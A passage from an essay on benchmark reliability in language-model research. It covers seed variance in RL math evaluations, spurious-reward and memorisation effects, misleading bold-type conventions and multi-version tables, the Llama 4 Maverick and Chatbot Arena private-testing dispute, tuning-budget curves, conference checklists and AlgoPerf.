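If answers are independent, the standard deviation of a model's score across runs can be at most 9.1 points on AIME and 2.2 on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Independent answers could not produce a standard deviation of 15 points on any of their tests, so that figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In their final results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 8 points, which still makes a single run almost useless for detecting a gain of 5 points.

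They recommend averaging at least ten runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points. This reduces only the error from random variation in the model's answers. Every run uses the same 30 questions, so averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions the competition set that year.

They also measured the effect of other settings:

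- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures usually gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores.
- Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points.
- Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and short answer limits cut off long solutions.
- Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.
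- Switching between two testing programs left one model at 26.6% but moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%.

If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by about 4 points, so roughly half of the 8-point spread across hardware clusters could be chance. The 4.5-point difference between testing programs comes from three seeds and could also be chance.

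The published tests differed in most of these settings at once. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the Oat-Zero team tested its models on AIME 2024 once, at temperature 0, with up to 3,000 tokens per answer. The DeepScaleR team averaged 16 attempts at temperature 0.6, with up to 32,768 tokens.

### Which gains survived one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested the starting and trained models with the same software and hardware, choosing the sampling settings separately for each model. They averaged ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500. R1-Distill is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its larger model R1. These are some of the results:

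| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

Almost all of Open-RS3's gain disappeared on re-evaluation. Its developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 attempts per question and found 30.9%, close to the 29.7% in the table. The published score is 3.7 standard deviations above that 29.7%, so one lucky seed probably doesn't explain it. Here the trained model's score was too high, whereas in the "Spurious Rewards"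 case the starting score was too low.

DeepScaleR kept its gain in both years. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the other RL-trained versions of R1-Distill gave no meaningful improvement. They support this with an opening figure in which the new averages lie within the range of the starting model's scores. That test is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL's lead over the starting model, calculated from their reported averages and standard deviations, is 3.7 standard errors in 2024 and 2.3 in 2025. The 2025 lead would not survive a correction for testing so many models, but a lead of that size on the newer questions is only weak support for their suggestion that FastCuRL had overfitted to the older ones.

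The evidence of overfitting is stronger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 and 0.1 points, respectively. The starting model's training data cannot have included the 2025 questions, which appeared after it was trained, but those questions may also have been harder for it.

SFT on solutions from stronger models improved scores in both years. OpenThinker scored 30.5% and 26.0%, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

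### When a gain is real

Even with a well-tested starting model, a higher score can come from habits or memories the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several surprising RL claims on different models and tasks, including that one training example is enough and that rewards need not be accurate. It measured how well each model already suited each task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Many of the surprising results appeared only where pass@k was already high. On harder tasks, the techniques behind these results taught the models little, while ordinary RL with correct rewards still worked.

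Shao and colleagues found a similar limit. Most of their uninformative rewards did not improve Llama and OLMo models. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues also explain how random rewards can change a model. GRPO measures each reward against the group average, so a random reward is as likely to push an answer's probability down as up, and the pushes should cancel. But GRPO also limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, and that limit is relative, here 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. Common habits can therefore grow more freely than rare ones, and in Qwen2.5-Math, writing code is a common habit that is associated with correct answers. When the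 researchers removed the limit, random rewards brought no improvement on average.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced part of this. Two RL algorithms that lack the limit left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy flat under random rewards. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, so the 21.4-point gain may not be typical of repeated runs.

Memorised test questions are another possible source of gains. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer for 58.0% of them, and a Llama 3 model for 2.8%. Qwen's figure on AIME 2025 was zero, but this is a weak comparison because the model solves fewer than one in ten of those problems even when it sees them whole. Still, 58.0% on unfinished questions is hard to explain without memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided the problem by generating new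 arithmetic questions, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady gains.

A low starting score can mislead this research too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats questions that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, and looks inside the model for signs that it memorized them. Some of these questions will have changed from wrong to right only because the trained model put its answer in a box.

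*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports another weakness of the entropy-based methods: rewarding low entropy made Qwen2.5-1.5B produce the same character whatever the prompt. The paper promotes a rival measure of confidence, so its authors had little incentive to find settings that would have prevented this collapse.

The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* and the ICML 2026 version both keep Shao and colleagues' headline gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. Both now add that such large gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The ICML version also recommends using spurious rewards as a control in future studies. That control avoids the dispute over the starting score because it compares two trained models under the same test. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whether the starting model scored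 49% or 64%.

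## Several versions of one method: which one gets the credit

The comparisons so far went wrong mainly because the baseline scored too low or took a different test. A table can also mislead when every score in it is correct, because the new method has several rows and the baseline has one. The invented table from the opening section has this problem. These are its scores without the SFT model:

| | Maths | Instructions | Chat |
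|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.1 | 63.2 | 31.2 |
| NewPO-A | **55.5** | 62.8 | **33.0** |
| NewPO-B | 53.9 | **64.5** | 31.9 |

"NewPO is best on every benchmark" is true of the pair and false of each version, and a user has to pick one version.

### More versions, more chances

Suppose that DPO and both versions of NewPO are equally good, and that each score contains independent noise. Each row is then equally likely to have the highest score in a column, so NewPO gets the bold type two times out of three. With $K$ versions, its chance is $K/(K+1)$ in one column and $(K/(K+1))^C$ in all of $C$ independent columns:

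| Versions of the new method | One column | All of three | All of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

Benchmark columns in a real table are not independent, because a lucky training run may do well on several benchmarks at once. This makes winning every column by chance more likely than the table suggests. If the versions are nearly the same model, though, the extra rows add few real chances of a lucky win.

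The SimPO team's comparison on Gemma has three SimPO rows and one DPO row, so even if the methods were equally good, a SimPO model would have come first on Arena-Hard 75% of the time.

The wins may also be real. NewPO-A might use a setting that helps with maths and harms instruction following. Fresh seeds would then reproduce the pattern, but no single model would have both strengths. A paper could fairly claim both if it proposed training two models and sending each question to the better one, and counted the extra compute.

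A method may change its settings within a table only where a user could do the same. A user can choose settings to suit the starting model, but then has one set of weights for every task. The LSC-DPO row in Qu and colleagues' main table uses a different target for each starting model, which is acceptable because a user could do that too. NewPO's bold scores need a different model for each column, which is much harder to justify.

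### What bold type can mean

Authors do not all use bold type in the same way. Suppose that each score in the invented table has a standard error of one point, so that two scores have to differ by about 2.8 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. The SFT model is far behind in every column. The number of bold scores then depends entirely on the convention:

| Bold marks | Bold scores |
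|---|---|
| The highest score in the column | 3, all NewPO |
| The highest score in each group of rows (baselines, new method) | 6, of which 3 are DPO's |
| A score significantly higher than all the others | 0 |
| Every score not significantly below the highest | 9, all but the SFT model's |

The second convention is useful when readers should not compare the groups with each other, for example because their models differ in size. But a reader who misses the caption may think the new method had the best result in the whole table. The last convention is the most informative of the four here, since it shows at a glance that the results do not distinguish the three trained models.

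Rounding adds a smaller problem. One question on GSM8K is worth 0.08 points, so two scores that both print as 61.4 are at most one question apart. Bolding both would be fairer than bolding only one based on digits that the reader cannot see.

One table in Li's study of training methods has the wrong score in bold. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on maths, then tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions on everyday situations. SimPO's 68.37 is in bold, although DPO scored 68.38. The gap is a single question, and the error has no consequences because Li's text correctly treats the differences in that table as negligible. But a reader who counted bold scores would credit SimPO instead of DPO with the higher score.

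Many tables also underline the second-best score. In the invented table, the underlines would go to DPO on maths and instructions and to NewPO-B on chat, giving NewPO four of the six marks. Two of three equally good rows would also get four marks on average, so the count doesn't show that NewPO is better. When two versions of one method come first and second, the best baseline gets no mark, however close its score was.

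### Leads that could be chance

The first convention, with no measure of uncertainty, is very common in medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. It covered 126 papers on classifying images and 221 on segmentation, which means marking out a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% of the papers printed the top method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported their claims with a significance test.

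The researchers then estimated how likely it was that each winner was not truly better than the runner-up. They did not have the papers' raw data, so for classification they used the reported accuracies, the test set size and an estimate, from other data, of how often two models are both right about the same image. This overlap matters because only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which model is better.

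The median lead was 0.01, or one percentage point, and the median classification test set had 500 images, so a typical winner got five more images right than the runner-up. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 49 of the images. The winner is then right on 27 of them and the runner-up on 22. A fair coin flipped 49 times would land heads at least 27 times in about 28% of trials. With 4,000 images and the same rates, the equivalent chance is only about 2%. This fits Christodoulou and colleagues' finding that a lead of 0.01 in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times larger than the median one.

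They put the probability of a false claim above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. The 86% is the share of classification papers with weak evidence, and the share with false claims is certainly lower. Their calculation initially treats either method as equally likely to be better, so the method with the higher score never has more than a 50% chance of being the worse one. A probability of 30% corresponds to a lead of about half a standard error, which is very weak evidence but still favours the new method.

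Christodoulou and colleagues go further and suggest that many of the new methods bring no benefit. That is plausible, but the calculation alone doesn't show it. One further argument is that the calculation uses the reported scores without adjusting them. If researchers tried several versions on the test images and reported the best, as they suspect often happens, the real risk is higher than the estimate.

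The same arithmetic applies to language models, although the result itself cannot be carried over directly. MATH-500 has 500 questions, as many as the median classification test set, so a one-point lead there is also five questions. In fine-tuning papers, scores also vary with the random seed.

A significance test would not fully solve the problem of several versions either. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes whether a difference chosen in advance exceeds the noise from how much noise contributes to the top position. Sorting a table by score favours lucky rows even if the test data are fresh and every model is evaluated only once. In the invented table, significance-testing whichever NewPO version scored best in each column would nearly double that column's chance of a false win over DPO, compared with testing one version chosen beforehand.

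### The GRPO versions in the OXRL study

In Li's study, too, one version's score became evidence for a whole family of methods. Besides SFT and four preference methods, Li tested three versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. These are "online" methods, which learn from answers the model writes during training, while the "offline" methods learn from a fixed dataset. SGRPO applies its loss token by token, while GSPO and CISPO work at the level of the whole answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.00 on GSM8K, GSPO 39.58 and CISPO 5.23, compared with 54.36 for SFT and 31.16 for the untrained model.

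Li reports that online RL came first at this size, naming SGRPO in brackets, and estimates the advantage of online over offline training at about 9 points. That estimate is the gap between SGRPO and DPO. Other comparisons of the same two families give very different answers:

| | Online | Offline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO against DPO | 58.0 | 49.1 | +8.9 |
| SGRPO against SFT, the best offline method | 58.0 | 54.4 | +3.6 |
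| Average of three online and five offline methods | 34.3 | 49.1 | −14.8 |
| The same averages without CISPO | 48.8 | 49.1 | −0.3 |

DPO's score equals the offline average, so the 9-point gap is between the best of three online methods and a typical offline one. The best online method leads the best offline method by 3.6 points.

The averages also don't fairly measure online RL. CISPO's run broke down numerically, and Li marks it as a pathological failure. The model got worse by 26 points, so nobody would use it. The GSPO and CISPO scores also come from checkpoints saved after the first of three passes, so GSPO might have caught up with more training. The averages do show that someone who chose a version of GRPO at random and ran it with Li's settings would have had a one in three chance of beating SFT.

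A claim about SGRPO alone is much better supported. SGRPO scored between 57.5 and 58.6 with three seeds, and every SFT run with a working seed scored below 55.2. That gap is too large compared with the noise to be explained by picking the luckiest of three versions. The version could also have been chosen fairly in advance, because SGRPO had already scored best of the three in the experiments at 0.5 billion parameters, with 32.45 against 19.86 and 0.15. A researcher who picked it there and then tested it at 1.5 billion would have got the same lead of 3.6 points.

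That claim is also narrower. At the smaller size, SGRPO was 1.5 points behind SFT, and on MATH, where the methods barely differed, it came fourth of five. SGRPO also took about six times as long to train as SFT, and SFT may have been under-tuned.

The GRPO versions undermine another of Li's conclusions. Li ranks the choice between online and offline training (about 9 points) far above the choice of loss function (about 1 point). But SGRPO and GSPO, two online methods with different losses, differ by 18 points, though some of that gap may come from GSPO's shorter training. Li does say elsewhere that the choice between token-level and answer-level losses matters greatly within online RL, and recommends SGRPO by name. Li also credits the whole family for one version's result only in the summary. The table clearly lists each version in its own row and marks each early checkpoint.

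### The two Mavericks

A similar transfer of credit occurred in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and cited a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. In the same sentence, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

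Meta had disclosed the difference, but it was easy to overlook in a sentence about how good Maverick was for its price. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the statement on his blog. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the leaderboard adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth.

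Many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score, as The Decoder points out, so a fall of 30 places may reflect only a small drop in score. But the two results belong to different models, and more votes for the experimental one would not have shown how good the released one was.

Other Llama 4 scores, besides the chat score, may also have come from a different model. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, Llama 4's results were a composite like NewPO's. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, also describes his falling-out with the company. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had a grievance, and his account does not identify which scores came from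 which model.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Meta had also tried many versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta models on the main Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 private models and Amazon had 7. Voters saw only anonymous answers, while the companies received the scores and could decide what to release. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 version does not name Meta, but describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made one model public in second place.

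The researchers identified the private models by collecting about 5,800 contests with a script and asking each model who had trained it. Models sometimes answer that question wrongly, and a few of the 27 gave only one or two usable answers. But a script that samples contests will also miss some models. This one found 6 from Cohere, while LMArena counted 9 over a slightly longer period. In its published reply, LMArena does not dispute the figure for Meta.

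Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their own experience submitting models. Because they had no access to the scores of other companies' private models, they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of 27, but not whether it did so or how much it gained.

Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulating a provider whose versions have an average score of 1200 and who publishes only the best. Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for pairwise choices that also underlies DPO. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes against the weaker model. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation,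 because more versions can only raise the expected maximum. By the calculation in the opening section, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points in the versions' scores, and the second implies 27.

They also ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard. In the first, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In the second, they submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each of which did well on different benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

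### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this would disappear as new votes came in. It also argues that helping companies find their best models is good.

The objection to the simulation is correct, as the two conflicting figures illustrate. The operators are also right that the identical copies prove little, because each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is not surprising. That uncertainty also makes it unfair to pick the higher score.

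The estimate of 11 points can be checked roughly. Near an even contest, one Arena point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. The share of wins after $n$ votes has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so the score has a standard error of

$$\frac{50/\sqrt{n}}{0.144}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{points}.$$

The standard error is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. Ties between answers reduce the noise, which may explain why the operators' figure is a little lower. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 22 points too high.

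These calculations cover only luck, because they are based on all the versions being equally good. But companies test versions because they expect them to differ, and the pair of 32-billion-parameter models suggests how much this could matter. If their gap of 38 points is typical, scores vary with a standard deviation of about 34 points, of which noise explains only a small part. The best of 20 such versions would score about 63 points above the average one, and only about 8 of those points would be luck, by the opening section's formula for the winner's overstatement. An estimate from one pair of models is extremely rough, but it shows how both sides could be right. LMArena measured the part of the gain that new votes remove, while Singh and colleagues' simulation also includes the part that remains.

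The remaining part is a real advantage with Arena's voters, so a user who shares their taste does get a better model, but it is a poor guide to which company has better methods. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several versions while the stronger family's submitted only one. Each private model also brings in users' prompts, which a company can train on. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

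The two sides also disagreed about whether companies had equal access. LMArena said any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and inferred that only some providers knew about the option.

LMArena denied having an "unstated policy", pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published under the organisation's earlier name (LMSYS, 2024), described private tests and private results, but the passage on unreleased models did not mention testing several versions at once. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that this was allowed, and a later copy of the rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes the added sentence.

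The operators had replied earlier on social media that their policy prevents companies from reporting the highest score from testing, because the leaderboard shows only the released model's score. Willison answered that this missed the point, because a company can still test several versions and release the one that scores highest.

### The policy in 2026

By 2026 the leaderboard had changed its name to Arena and adopted part of what its critics wanted. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a provider could test at once, suggesting three. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Providers may test multiple versions anonymously, receive the results privately, and withdraw versions. But once a publicly released model is being tested, nobody can stop the test or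 withhold the score.

The main change, which addresses luck, is that when a provider tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In 2025 LMArena had planned this only for providers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, with a requirement of 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every model tested this way, but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed or whether votes from the anonymous test still count. If they do, a rating with 1,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would keep about a third of the original bias, or 7 of the 22 points in the example above.

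Another rule addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a provider that wants a leaderboard score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the text in force in October 2026, keeps these rules and drops a sentence that let providers choose a system prompt for a public model's test. It still allows multiple private versions and does not require Arena or the provider to publish how many there were.

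## Reporting rules and what each would have caught

Arena's rules apply only to the companies on its leaderboard, but researchers and conferences have also proposed rules for papers. We can test these rules on the cases described so far by asking whether readers would have noticed each fault if the paper had followed the rule.

### Score as a function of tries

A table that reports the best of 48 tries for one method and the best of 3 for another compares search budgets as well as methods. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that papers report how good a result a user could expect from a search of each size. This needs no extra training, because a team that has run a random search already has the scores. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed the same quantity.

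Suppose the search produced $B$ validation scores. Let $\hat P(V\le v)$ be the share of them at or below $v$, and $\hat P(V<v)$ the share below $v$. If $n$ tries are independent draws from these scores, they all land at or below $v$ with probability $\hat P(V\le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that they all land below $v$ leaves the probability that the best one is exactly $v$. The expected best score is therefore

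$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_v v\left[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right].$$

In an invented example, a DPO search produced validation scores of 48, 52, 53 and 55. With two tries, the best score is 48 with probability $(1/4)^2=1/16$, and 52 with probability $(2/4)^2-(1/4)^2=3/16$. For 53 and 55 the probabilities are 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 53.4. In the same example, the search for NewPO produced 30, 45, 54 and 58.

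| Tries | DPO | NewPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 53.4 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 54.3 | 56.1 |

A conventional table would show 55 and 58, but not that DPO is the better choice for someone who can make only one or two tries.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real searches. In classifying sentence sentiment, logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network for searches of up to 10 tries, but a lower one for larger searches. They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published scores. One paper had compared four models on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 tries to match its published score, while the paper's new model needed about 20. With a larger budget, all four models improved well beyond their published scores. The difference in tries suggests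 that the new model was tuned more than the simplest baseline, although the estimate depends on search ranges that Dodge and colleagues had to choose because the original paper gave none.

In the re-run of LoRA variants, a user who picks one of the six learning rates tabulated earlier for Qwen3-0.6B at random would average 38.6 with PiSSA and 36.2 with LoRA. With two different rates, LoRA leads by 47.1 to 45.5, and with all six it leads by 49.6 to 49.4. PiSSA's lead on a single try depends on the highest of the six rates. Without that rate, LoRA leads on a single try too, by 43.2 to 42.8.

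The curve depends on the search range as well as the number of tries. It would have shown that SimPO's larger search explained little of its lead over DPO, but it would not have revealed that DPO's range of $\beta$ stopped too early, because the curve for a poor range also levels off smoothly.

### The dispute over the formula

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula underestimates the expected best score on average. It treats two tries as two draws from the observed scores and can draw the same run twice, which lowers the estimate. Their alternative averages the best score over every set of $n$ different runs. DPO's four scores form six pairs, in which 52 is the best score once, 53 twice and 55 three times, for an average of 53.8. The same calculation gives 54.5 for NewPO, which now leads at two tries instead of trailing.

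In simulations based on real searches with 50 runs, Tang and colleagues also tested confidence intervals that other researchers had computed by resampling the scores. At a budget of 20 tries, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their formula was biased but defended its use. In a simulation with 30 runs, the unbiased formula's estimates varied more from one search to the next and had a larger mean squared error. They then took 100 real runs of each of two text classifiers and repeatedly sampled 15 to 30 runs of each. The unbiased formula ranked the worse classifier first more often than the biased one did.

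That ranking test covers only the case where the budget $n$ equals the number of runs. There is only one way to choose all the runs, so the unbiased estimate is the highest score, which most papers already print. The reply provides good evidence that the 2019 formula ranks methods more reliably than the raw maximum, but it provides little evidence about smaller budgets, where the two formulas nearly agree. With 48 runs and a budget of 12, the top run gets a weight of 0.22 in the original formula and 0.25 in the unbiased one. At a budget of 48, the weights are 0.64 and 1.

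A team can therefore avoid most of the dispute by plotting the curve only up to about a quarter of the runs it has. The unbiased formula suits a grid search because it gives the exact average over all ways of picking $n$ cells. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later provided confidence bands that are valid for any distribution of scores, and recommended using the median best score instead of the mean.

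Neither formula removes the luck in the scores themselves, so a validation score that is high by chance raises the whole curve. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that in most cases of interest no unbiased estimate of the best setting's true score exists. Retesting the chosen setting with new seeds and new questions gives an estimate that is, if anything, too low, because the chosen setting's true score can't exceed the best setting's. For a new method, underestimating that score is safer than overestimating it.

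### What the conferences ask authors

*Show Your Work* also included a checklist, which conferences on natural language processing (NLP) adopted in 2020. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had introduced one of its own. Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2026 had to include a completed checklist or face rejection without review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main NLP conferences, requires a Responsible NLP checklist. The two forms differ in what authors have to report:

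| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Search | How the authors chose the settings | The search and its results |
| Search ranges and number of tries | Not named | Not named |
| Chosen settings | Yes | Yes |
| Data used to choose them | Not named | Yes, and normally not the test data |
| Error bars | Yes, including what varied between runs | Yes |
| Mean, maximum or single run | Not named | Yes |
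| Software | Commands and environment | Versions and any modifications |
| Baselines | Scripts for baselines as well as the new method | Not named |

The 2020 NLP form had separate items for the bounds of each hyperparameter and the number of search trials. The current form merges them into one question about the experimental setup. Neither conference asks how much the authors tuned each baseline. The PiSSA team could have answered every question truthfully and still compared PiSSA with LoRA at a single learning rate. The same is true of most of the 46 papers in which the audit of LoRA research found this kind of comparison.

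The forms probably did improve reporting. Before they existed, Dodge and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen papers from the NLP conference EMNLP 2018. Of these, 74% included the best settings, but only 10% included the number of tries and 8% the search bounds. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 and found signs that more authors were reporting hyperparameters and summary statistics. But these results are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, because authors filled in the forms about their own work.

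Authors' checklist answers can be too generous. Reviewers generally accepted papers with more "yes" answers at higher rates, but they accepted papers with "yes" for every item less often than that trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything without checking. They also cite a study of NeurIPS 2019 in which 38.8% of authors said they had provided code, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. If NLP authors overstated at the same rate, about 33% of submissions would have linked to code, rather than the 46% that claimed to.

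A "yes" on error bars can also rest on evidence that doesn't measure variation in the main results. In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system that answers questions about tables. They answered "yes" on error bars, citing significance tests for several side analyses but only a fixed seed for the main accuracy results. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the score would change with another seed. Their system samples some of its text at random, so another seed would produce different answers. Chance probably doesn't explain their 15.8-point lead over the strongest open baseline, but it could more easily explain the 2.9 points they credit to one component, the planner.

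Some checklist answers are promises to disclose something later. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) answered "yes" on open code because they would publish it upon acceptance. They did, but the published checklist still has the old answer. They also answered "yes" on computing resources and promised to provide as much information as possible.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which the organisers used a language model to check authors' checklist answers. In one example, the model treated the authors' statement that they had reported error bars as a sign that they had followed the guidelines. A useful check would have tested whether the error bars covered the main result.

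Publishing the forms is a better safeguard because any reader can then compare an answer with the paper. NeurIPS publishes them, and the NLP conferences began to do so with EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, but an honest "no" usually does not. The NeurIPS form, reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026), gives the amount of computation needed for error bars as an example of an acceptable reason for answering "no".

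### One tuning rule for every entrant

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, goes further than disclosure by fixing the tuning budget. It measures how quickly an algorithm trains a model to a target validation score. Entrants can change the algorithm but not the model, the data or the hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, in which 18 entries from 10 teams were scored on eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition.

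In one contest, each team submitted a single search space for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from it for each task and kept the fastest successful run. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median. In the other contest, entrants got no outside tuning, and any time an algorithm spent tuning itself counted as training time.

Distributed Shampoo, the winner with outside tuning, trained about 28% faster on average than a baseline the organisers had tuned for that contest. Without outside tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. On one image task, the baseline and two entries reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions but not in the three required, so a team that ran the task once could have reported success or failure, depending on the seed.

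AlgoPerf addresses tuning asymmetry mainly by making each team responsible for its own algorithm. Under this rule, the SimPO team would have chosen SimPO's values of $\beta$, so Li would not have chosen 0.1. The rule doesn't equalise skill, since a team that submits a poor search space will still get a poor result.

It also doesn't ensure that the right idea gets the credit. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round with 13 entries and nine tasks, in which every entry had to use one configuration throughout. Second place went to AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term memory of past gradients to AdamW, the standard optimiser. The entry phased this memory in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory never had much effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version in which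 the memory did take effect came twelfth, with a score of 0.25 instead of 0.52. The organisers found the problem by examining the entry's settings, and could not have found it from the ranking alone.

Two entries based on the optimiser Muon also had very different scores, 0.28 and 0.42. The organisers separated the causes by changing one thing at a time. Better hyperparameters added 0.109 with the faster implementation and 0.086 with the slower one, so they explain between 62% and 79% of the gap. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily have attributed the gap to the faster code.

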